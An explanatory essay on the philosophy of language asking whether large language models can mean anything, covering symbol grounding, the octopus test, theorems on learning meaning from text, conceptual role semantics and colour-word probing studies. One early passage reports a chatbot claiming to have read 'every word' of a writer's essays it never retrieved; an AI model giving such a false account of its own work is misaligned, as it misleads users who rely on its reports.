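# Can large language models mean anything?

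## What does it mean to ask whether a language model can mean something?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing one small unit at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold a conversation. Whether such a program can mean anything by the sentences it produces is a question in the philosophy of language. The answer depends on what meaning is, which philosophers disagreed about long before chatbots existed.

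Most of the difficulty is already present in a very dull exchange. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and the chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take the example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They begin by narrowing it: they ask whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and set aside whether the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital. The narrowing is worth copying, because the question "does it mean anything?" runs together at least four others:

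- Does the sentence have its ordinary meaning?
- Are any of the model's internal states about Madrid?
- Does the model itself mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
- Does the model understand?

### Four questions about one answer

Sentence meaning is the literal content a sentence has in a language on an occasion of use. The occasion matters because words like "them" and "here" refer to different things in different conversations. If the chatbot's string of letters is an English sentence with its usual meaning, it is true, and replacing "Madrid" with "Barcelona" would make it false.

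Most people who use or build chatbots take it for granted that the outputs mean something. Stone and Stojnić cite the columnist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a children's camp open on two odd days. The camps it listed existed, and Klein enrolled his children in one. Engineers who train a chatbot to be honest likewise assume that its outputs can be true or false, and outputs without meaning could be neither. Anyone who complains of "hallucination", the tendency of chatbots to output made-up facts and quotations, makes the same assumption. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg found that ChatGPT had not retrieved her essays at all, though it had output that it was reading "every word".

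These habits of speech do not settle the matter, because a reader can get a lot out of a string that has no meaning of its own. Suppose a box of Scrabble tiles falls on the floor and six of them happen to spell MADRID. Anyone who walks in will read the name of a city, but that meaning is attributed, because it comes entirely from the reader. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state or an output has whether or not an outside interpreter assigns it any. A letter that nobody opens, for example, still means what its writer wrote. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that chatbot text, like the tiles, has only attributed meaning. But they accept that the outputs seem meaningful, and that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Both sides would therefore predict Klein's success with the camp. Guinzburg's complaint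 is a little more awkward for the sceptic, who has to say that the falsehood lies in Guinzburg's natural reading of the string.

Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by an utterance, and it can differ from sentence meaning. A tired traveller who says "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" may mean that Madrid is. A recorded announcement at a railway station has a sentence meaning, but the loudspeaker means nothing by it. So a chatbot's sentence could be meaningful, and true, without the chatbot meaning anything.

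The verb "mean" has two senses that are easy to confuse, and the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished them in 1957. Smoke means fire in the sense that it is a sign of fire, so if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. A remark that there is a fire, however, means that there is a fire even when there is none. Somebody also meant something by the remark, which Grice explained by the speaker's intentions towards an audience. Nobody disputes that a chatbot's output has the sort of meaning that smoke has. The word "Madrid" on the screen, for example, is a sign that "Madrid" often appeared near "capital of Spain" in the model's training text. The dispute is over whether the output also has the sort of meaning that a remark has.

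Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out, as the name "Madrid" picks out the city. States inside a head can apparently pick things out too. A dog that remembers where it buried a bone has a state about the bone, even though it has no sentences. A language model holds many numbers in memory while it produces an answer. The question about internal states, which concerns language only indirectly, if at all, is whether any of those numbers are about the city in the way the dog's memory is about the bone.

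Understanding is the hardest of the four to define, because researchers use the word for different things. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says that current models have "functional understanding" in bounded domains, because they generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but that they lack human-like, experiential understanding. Two people could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it understands, if one means reliable performance and the other means conscious grasp.

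### What a theory of meaning has to explain

Stating what a word means is different from explaining why it means that. Anyone can check in an atlas that "Madrid" refers to the capital of Spain. A theory in metasemantics, the study of what fixes meaning, identifies the facts that make this so. It has to explain why "Madrid" in the exchange above refers to the Spanish city rather than to the village of Madrid in New Mexico or to nothing at all.

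A theory of meaning also has to allow for mistakes. A person who says that Barcelona is the capital of Spain has said something false about Barcelona. If words referred to whatever would make their user's sentences true, that person would have said something true about Madrid, and nobody could ever be wrong. This requirement will matter for chatbots, because they are wrong fairly often.

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of fact to explain what gives words their meaning, including the relations of words to other words, the history of a word in a community, the intentions of speakers, and the functions of speakers' internal states. These proposals mostly agree about people, who have all four, but they disagree about chatbots. According to Stone and Stojnić, much of the scepticism about chatbots rests on the influential view that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate.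 Cappelen and Dever respond to this scepticism by arguing that the philosophy of language should be rethought so that it no longer centres on human speakers. Stone and Stojnić think this is unnecessary, because a proper account of how human language works already covers chatbots, whether or not they have minds.

### How a language model produces the answer

To apply any of these theories, we need to know what happens between the user's question and the chatbot's reply. Software first cuts the question into tokens, the units that a model reads and outputs. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself, as "appiness"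 shows.

Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes it. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, so the vector for "bat" carries features of both the animal and the sports equipment. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every vector based on its context. The layers do this mainly through an operation called attention, which computes for each token a weighted combination of information from the tokens before it, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

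After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability that a particular token comes next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It produces "Madrid", then "is", then "the", and so on to the end of the sentence.

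The results depend on the model's weights, a huge collection of numbers that nobody sets by hand. During pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over a body of text, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The error is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9, and zero for 1.

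Pre-training produces a model that continues text well but is poor at conversation. Given "What is the capital of Spain?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Portugal?", as in a list of quiz questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model first on examples of questions with suitable answers and then on people's rankings of alternative answers, so that it favours replies that people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

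This account includes only tokens going in and coming out, not the city of Madrid. One might conclude that the mechanism settles our questions about meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason in roughly this way. They argue that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a language model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. Post-training optimises models for things other than prediction, and in any case a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. They seem to be right about this. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but reproducing is not all we do. Similarly, a full list of the electrical events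 in a Spaniard's brain would not mention Madrid, though the Spaniard can think about Madrid. But none of this is a reason to believe that a model's states *are* about Madrid. We can't settle that from the training objective alone, so we have to work out what would count as meaning on a given theory and look for it in trained models.

### How divided researchers are

In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, split almost evenly on a similar question. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) conducted the survey for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They counted the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could,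 given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". The respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and their guesses averaged 49%, close to the actual figure.

The even split hides large differences between groups. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and 58% among men and 37% among women. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, so the overall figure is probably somewhat too high. Reducing the Americans' share to 35%, without changing anyone's answers, lowers agreement to about 45%. A bigger problem is that Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer by whatever definition they thought the field should use, so some people who agreed may hold the same view of language models as some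 who disagreed.

A more recent survey is weak evidence that opinion has shifted in the models' favour. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues take as a change since 2022. But the earlier statement was about what some model could do in principle, while the later question was about existing systems, and leaving a box unticked is not the same as saying that models understand anything. The same list included embodiment, meaning being situated in a physical environment, and 47% of respondents did not tick that as lacking either, although ChatGPT has no body. When asked directly whether current systems are intelligent, 71% said no.

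*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a 2020 poll in which 82% of philosophers rejected, or leaned against, the view that the AI systems of the day were conscious. Whether a language model can mean something is a related but separate question, because a person can deny that a chatbot is conscious and still think that its sentence about Madrid is true.

People who write about meaning itself disagree on more specific points. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard sorts them by whether they attribute semantics to language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both; by whether they take semantics to be inference between expressions or reference to things; and by whether they trace reference to causes inside or outside the system. Of the sixteen possible combinations, Søgaard finds people arguing for five and defends a sixth.

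Many current systems do more than process text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) often uses the term "large language model" to include systems that take in images and issue commands to tools such as web browsers. This may seem to make the old puzzle obsolete, since a system that can examine a photograph of Madrid, or book a hotel there, has a link to the city that text does not supply. Of the 2022 respondents, 67% agreed that a model with access to images or sensor data could understand language, 16 points more than for text alone.

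The text-trained model is still the test case, because it isolates what language can contribute on its own. If text is enough for a model to mean something, a system with a camera already has what it needs. Anyone who thinks text is not enough must explain what the camera adds, since, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, such systems turn images into tokens too. The best-known argument that text is not enough, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test, concerns a learner that has only other people's messages to learn from.

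## Can the meaning of words be learned from text alone?

Thirty years before the octopus example, the psychologist Stevan Harnad raised much the same difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), using a dictionary. Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. You look up a word and find characters you can't read, and looking those up only leads to more of them. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient languages do something like it, helped by already speaking another language and knowing a good deal about the world. But he thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, because every word would lead only to other meaningless words.

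The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a system could have intrinsic meaning if the system connects them only to other symbols. Harnad posed it for the AI programs of his time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. The rules depended only on the symbols' shapes, so a program could use the symbol HORSE correctly in every inference even though nothing connected the symbol to horses. Harnad argued that such symbols, like the words in a book, have only the meaning people attribute to them.

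The proposed solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would store sensory images of horses, learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and apply the word "horse" to whatever has those features. It could then learn more words from descriptions, just as someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes a similar point about dictionaries, which work because readers already know enough of the words in the definitions. Text can clearly teach new words to a reader who already knows some, so the dispute is about whether it can teach a learner that starts with none.

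A language model is such a learner, but it is a neural network, and Harnad was criticising symbol systems. He denied that neural networks are symbol systems, and even suggested using them to learn to recognise horses. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) therefore takes the 1990 argument to apply only to symbolic AI, which leaves open whether a model's vectors have a grounding problem of their own. Still, Harnad meant his networks to receive sensory input, and a text-trained model receives only tokens. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he concludes that ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", but admits that it does much better than one would have expected.

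### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aim the worry directly at language models. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, on their definition, is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents that people can convey with them. For example, one pair in M is the sentence "Open the window!" and the intent to get somebody to open the window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. This is close to speaker meaning, but Bender and Koller hold that the conventional meaning of a sentence must also connect it to something outside language.

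In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

Bender and Koller think the octopus might pass for B in small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A supplies all the meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A, who has a couple of sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, and if A survived, A would now discover the deception.

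We can set out the argument like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A model in pre-training receives only expressions.
3. A learner that receives only expressions cannot learn how they relate to anything outside language.
4. So a model cannot learn meaning from pre-training.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a similar reconstruction. Philosophers have disputed the definition of meaning, as later sections will show, but the argument depends mainly on the claim that a learner cannot get from expressions to what lies outside them. This claim does not follow from the other two premises. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from the path of Uranus before anyone had knowingly observed Neptune, because Neptune affected Uranus's path. People's intentions and surroundings likewise affect what they write. Bender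 and Koller say that whatever the octopus learns is a "reflection" of the islanders' intents. The question is therefore how much a learner can infer from that reflection about what lies outside the text.

They offer some evidence from child development. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart by listening to a person in the room but not by listening to a recording. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because television has pictures, so those children had access to more than form but had nobody to talk to. The way children learn also doesn't tell us what a very different learner could extract from trillions of words.

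### A failed prediction

Besides their claim about meaning, Bender and Koller make a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". To see how a model would do in the octopus's place, they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its replies was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller suggested that the sum was beyond "any pure LM".

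This prediction has held up badly. Current chatbots can add three and five, usually say what a short program will output, and give sensible advice about bears and catapults. A defender could reply that these chatbots are not pure language models, because post-training gives them people's rankings and tasks with checked answers, and many have also trained on images. Bender and Koller did exempt systems with that sort of extra data. But models could already do simple sums after pre-training alone, so the reply defends only part of the prediction.

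Their mistake seems to be the argument that more text would not help. They reasoned that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. That would be true if memorising were the only alternative to grasping meaning, but a model that has learned general patterns can answer a question nobody has asked before. It has also been trained on survival guides, whereas the octopus had only the two islanders' chat.

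The failure of the prediction does not by itself refute the claim about meaning. Inferring meaning from good answers requires a further premise, that nothing could answer so well without it, and a sceptic can reject that premise. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, John Searle supposed that a system gave perfect answers and still denied that it understood. Bender and Koller reasoned similarly about translation, writing that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate accurately, a surprising consequence would be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

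The move is consistent, but it takes away most of the octopus story's force. If no reply about the bear could count in favour of meaning, then the octopus's bad reply was not evidence against it either. The argument is left with the premise that form alone does not contain enough information. It remains true that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and a model that accepts only text cannot do so either.

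The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and several co-authors introduced in 2021, has had a similar history. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the phrase describes a language model as a system that recombines bits of text according to their probabilities, without any connection to meaning. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that the best models of the day invariably lapsed into incoherence, which suggested that the label fitted, but that it might be premature to assume future models would be the same. Such lapses are now much rarer, so they no longer offer much support for the label.

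"Stochastic" is still accurate, because the software does draw tokens according to their probabilities, but whether "parrot" is accurate depends on the same disputed premise. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is right that fluency does not settle the question. *Understanding AI* (2024) rejects the label for other reasons. It argues that grounding comes in degrees and has functional, social and causal forms, and that models already understand their own output in an elementary sense.

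### What a learner can recover from equations

Bender and Koller's other test replaces English with Java, a programming language. A model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and then has to produce the output of a given program. They argue that it could not, because the code does not show what happens when a computer runs it. But they concede that programmers often include tests, which are lines of code asserting that an expression has a certain value, and that these give a partial link to what the code does if the learner can interpret them.

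Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this complication into a mathematical question. Their learner is a program that never sees the value of any expression. It can make any number of queries, but each reveals only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must assign each expression its own code so that a second program can tell from two codes and a context, without further queries, whether the expressions have the same value there.

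They proved that the learner can always do this if the language is "strongly transparent", which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, for example, the learner lists all the strings in a fixed order, beginning 0, 1, 2 and so on. To find a code for "2+6", it asks whether the expression equals "0", then "1", and continues until it gets a yes at "8". Since "8" is the ninth string, the code for "2+6" is 9. In the same way, "4+4" gets the code 9 and "3+4" gets 8. The learner can now tell which sums are equal without being told what any of them comes to.

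The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, programs contain a test of whether a number n is less than M, where M is hidden and may be infinite. The learner has to work out which values of n make the test true. Suppose it asks about n = 1, 50 and 1000, and the answer is "true" each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1001, in which case the test is false for n = 1001. If the learner also asks about 1001 and the answer is "true", M could still be 1002. After any finite number of "true" answers, M could be infinite or just above the largest n tested, and the learner can't tell which, so no procedure works for every M.

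The impossibility proof is valid, but I would not conclude much about grounding from it, because a learner that could run the programs would also fail. After any finite number of runs, it could not tell a very large M from an infinite one. The proof also requires the learner to be right in all of infinitely many cases. If n has an upper limit, according to the paper, the learner can find the answer quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, about twenty questions are enough.

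Real models can do something like what the positive theorem describes. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on equations between logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Although the training data never equated a formula with plain "true" or "false", the model could determine whether new formulas were true with 97% accuracy on average. When the researchers changed the language so that some negations altered the value of words elsewhere in the formula, average accuracy fell to 91% and became much less stable. The first result is a good reply to the "three plus five" example, and the researchers present it as one.

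However, a test of whether the model's internal states encoded which formulas had the same value did no better than chance unless the training data included formulas equated with themselves. People seldom write the equivalent in ordinary language, such as "a dog is a dog."

English is also far from transparent. Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, though they are the same man. Wu and colleagues found no sign that the language models GPT-2 or BERT represented this effect of "believes". Both models are old and small, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

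### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

Equations are rare in ordinary writing, but entailment is common. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", if "a cat" means at least one cat. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that such relations are reflected in the probabilities of texts.

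Their simplest case assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when a speaker who begins with x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. That is, p(x, y) = p(x, x), where p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

A small example shows why. Half the speakers have one cat and half have two. Everybody says two sentences, and the only sentences are "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". One-cat owners can only say "I have a cat" twice. Two-cat owners are equally likely to say either sentence each time, so each of their four possible texts has a probability of 1/4 among them. The probability that a random speaker has two cats and produces a given one of these texts is therefore 1/8.

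| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 1/8 |
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 1/8 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 1/8 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 5/8 |

The top two rows are equal, so having two cats entails having a cat, but the bottom two differ, so having a cat does not entail having two. Someone who knew no English could infer this from the probabilities.

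Nobody talks like this, of course, so the main theorem uses more realistic speakers, modelled on Grice's account of conversation. They prefer sentences that give the listener more information and cost less effort, and they gain nothing by repeating what the listener already knows. For them, x entails y when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops. The right-hand side measures how likely people are to say y, compared with stopping, when they have just said y and it would be entirely redundant. If y is equally redundant after x, then x already contained it. As the researchers later acknowledged in an erratum, the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x, so it is not a perfect test.

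The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the language model is "ideal", meaning that it has learned the probability of every text exactly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting texts would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can generalise instead of counting, but the equation depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do, so training does little to make the model's estimate of that probability accurate.

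Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They used pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed pairs from the others imperfectly but well above chance, and better models were generally more accurate. But on the general collections of sentences, entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the others, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Pairs where entailment depended on "and" or "or" mostly behaved as predicted.

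Merrill and colleagues suspect that the theory is wrong about people. They found that the preceding five sentences already entailed 0.24% of the sentences in their Wikipedia sample and 1.88% of those in their news sample. If speakers always avoided redundancy, the figure would be well under 0.01%. Real writers sum up at the end and repeat themselves for emphasis. For example, a restaurant reviewer who had complained of a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon."

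This explanation is plausible, though a model might also favour an entailed sentence because it shares words and a topic with the sentence before. The researchers learned from the human labels that the test needed reversing, which someone with only the text would not know. So the experiment is decent evidence that models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but it gives little support to the theory of how that information gets there.

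### Applying the theorems to ordinary text

Neither theorem's assumptions hold for ordinary text, in which people lie, write fiction and disagree with one another. Disagreement is a serious problem for the 2021 approach, because a learner that knows only that somebody would equate two expressions may be unable to tell whether they have the same value. Probabilities help because they also reflect how many people say a thing and what else those people say. In 2022, Merrill and colleagues proved more generally that any relation of meaning between sentences can in principle be recovered from an ideal model, as long as a difference in that relation would make some difference to what people write. But the proof doesn't give a method for recovering it, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

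These results are enough to reject the idea that text contains no information about meaning, but they do not establish that any particular model has extracted that information. They also do not provide the link to the world that Bender and Koller asked for, since the learner recovers only relations between expressions. Suppose that our speakers had owned boats instead of cats, and that "cat" had been the word for a boat. They would have produced the same texts with the same probabilities, and the same entailments would have held. Merrill and colleagues accepted in 2021 that if meaning is a matter of which real objects words pick out, a system with only text cannot, in a direct sense, understand it.

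A much larger vocabulary would rule out many such reinterpretations, because cats and boats differ in all sorts of ways that people write about. But it would do so only by adding more relations among words. Some philosophers think meaning consists of such relations, and if they are right, the learner would not be missing anything.

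## Can meaning consist in relations among words?

According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from the role that the matching concept plays in a person's thinking. That role includes what leads the person to apply the concept, what they infer from it, and what they do as a result. Someone who infers from "Ana is an aunt" that Ana is female and has a niece or nephew, and would also make the reverse inference, has most of what it takes to mean *aunt*. If the theory is correct, a learner with the right pattern of inferences has the meaning.

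People often confuse this theory with the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, states it as the claim that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose we count how often three words occur near "cup", "drink" and "road" in some collection of texts:

| | cup | drink | road |
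|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| coffee | 50 | 35 | 2 |
| gravel | 1 | 0 | 45 |

Each row is a vector, and a standard measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This comes to more than 0.99 for "tea" and "coffee" but only about 0.04 for "tea" and "gravel". Language models learn their vectors instead of counting.

The distributional hypothesis is a claim about evidence for meaning. It could be true even if meaning were only reference, since tea and coffee are similar drinks and people write similar things about them. Conceptual role semantics is a claim about what meaning *is*, and it involves different relations. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar, but anyone who learns that the soup is hot will infer that it is not cold. A person's concept of heat is also connected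 to perception and action, such as pulling a hand away from a stove. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt calls the surrounding text that a model works with "co-text" and points out that Wittgenstein had much more than this in mind when he connected meaning with use.

So a word's distribution is at best a clue to its conceptual role.

### Meaning without reference

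In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply to Bender and Koller that the octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning. They give several kinds of counterexample to that assumption. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning, though no such machine could exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both without knowing that they named the same object.

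Piantadosi and Hill's best example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell them only as barcodes. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word, yet we recognise them as stamps because we pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. In their view, the links to payment, letters and delivery give the word its meaning, and also let us work out what it refers to.

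These examples show that there is more to meaning than reference, but they don't show that reference is dispensable. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it is. They treat it as one optional aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. On their view, the octopus has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like.

So nobody can tell from a model's architecture, training data or training objective whether it means anything. We have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill expect to find the right relations there because people's concepts helped to produce the text that models learn from. They also mention a mathematical result that the geometry of a system with several dimensions can sometimes, but not always, be reconstructed from a record of one. They accept that whether models have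 managed such a reconstruction is an empirical question.

The computer scientist Christopher Manning argues similarly that a person who learns only that a shehnai is like an Indian oboe has some grasp of the word. Durt replies that the comparison helps only people who already understand "oboe", which is an instance of Harnad's dictionary problem. But the problem does not refute conceptual role semantics, which denies that words have to get their meanings one at a time. A large enough network of relations might give meaning to all the words in it at once.

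### The rules for "and"

The theory works best for logical words, which do not seem to refer to anything. Many of its supporters say that two rules fix the meaning of "and":

- **Introduction:** from A and B, taken separately, infer "A and B".
- **Elimination:** from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B.

If the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, they settle when "A and B" is true. When A and B are both true, the introduction rule leads to "A and B", so it must be true too. When either is false, "A and B" must be false, because otherwise the elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. So "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are. Someone who infers "Ana or Ben left" from "Ana left", but not the reverse, follows different rules for "or" than for "and", and means something different by it.

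A language model that keeps to the two rules would therefore seem to mean *and*. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, both that the rules give the meaning of "and" and that models follow them. They still deny that a model's "and" means anything. The rules are templates with blanks, and they concern truth only if whatever fills the blanks can be true or false. Otherwise all that remains is a pattern with two values, and an electrical component called an AND-gate has the same pattern. Its output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high:

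| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high can be read as computing either "and" or "or", and nothing in its wiring favours either reading. If "high" stands for true, the gate computes "and". If "low" stands for true, the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or".

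Unlike the gate, a speaker makes inferences, and inferences have a direction. Someone who infers A from "A and B", but doesn't infer "A and B" from A alone, cannot mean *or* by "and", however we label the values. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a model making these inferences is still only moving from one string to another. The case against a model meaning *and* then depends on their further argument that its sentences express nothing because it lacks the necessary intentions. If the sentences on either side of "and" got their content from somewhere else, the two rules could be enough to give "and" its meaning.

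### One structure, many interpretations

The same difficulty arises outside logic. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued, against Bertrand Russell, that any structure can be found in any collection with enough members if we are free to choose which relations count. For example, we can pair 18 colour words with 18 Spanish towns in any order, and define the "distance" between two towns as the distance between the vectors of their paired words. The towns then have exactly the same structure as the words. There are about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair them, and the structure alone gives no reason to think the words refer to colours rather than towns.

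Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper extends the example of cats and boats from one word to a whole language, English*, which has the syntax and statistics of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on English.

The best answer is to rule out made-up relations. How similar two colours look, or how many kilometres separate two towns, does not depend on how we pair them with words. If a pairing must preserve such relations, almost all of the 6.4 × 10¹⁵ candidates fail. Søgaard argues that language models represent meanings because their word spaces are "near isomorphic" to perceptual and physical spaces, and to the word spaces of other languages. Two spaces are isomorphic if their members can be paired so that all the relations match. There is good evidence for the claim about other languages. Piantadosi and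 Hill cite work in which researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages, and translated between them, without being told which words corresponded.

Even a perfect match between words and colours, however, would not by itself make the words about the colours. A damp patch on a ceiling may happen to have the shape of Spain, but it is not a map of Spain. Resemblance also runs both ways, so Spain resembles the patch, yet Spain is not about the patch. Søgaard's defender can reply that the match is no accident, since the model learned from text written by people who saw the colours. This seems a good reply, but it relies on causes as well as structure, so it no longer explains meaning by relations among words alone. Havlík (2023) reports in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that Søgaard also treats pointing at things as crucial to understanding language.

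### Colour words

Colour is a good test of how close the match is, because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. In a colour space called CIELAB, each colour is a point, and the distance between two points corresponds roughly to how different the colours look.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used data from 51 English speakers who had each named 330 colour samples. They took the 18 most common names and located each in the CIELAB colour space at the average position of the samples it was used for. They then put the names into simple sentences and extracted their vectors from text-trained models such as BERT. They ranked all pairs of names by similarity in the model and in CIELAB, and compared the rankings.

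With these controlled sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Roughly speaking, if we pick two pairs of colours, the model and the colour space agree 62% of the time on which pair is more alike. The match was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But much simpler word vectors, which do not change with context, scored 0.23.

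These models are old, but newer ones do not look very different. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested five text-trained models on thousands of colour descriptions. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the match with CIELAB peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 out of 1, usually in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. These scores are not comparable with BERT's because they use a different measure. At the peak, the match was three to four times better for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal".

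Even the peak may overstate what the models have learned about colour. In three of the five models, the peak came before the first layer, when the vector for a description is just the average of its tokens' starting vectors. "Dark green" and "light green" are close there partly because they share a word. The models' spaces for different languages matched one another much better than they matched CIELAB, and Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour more than how colours look.

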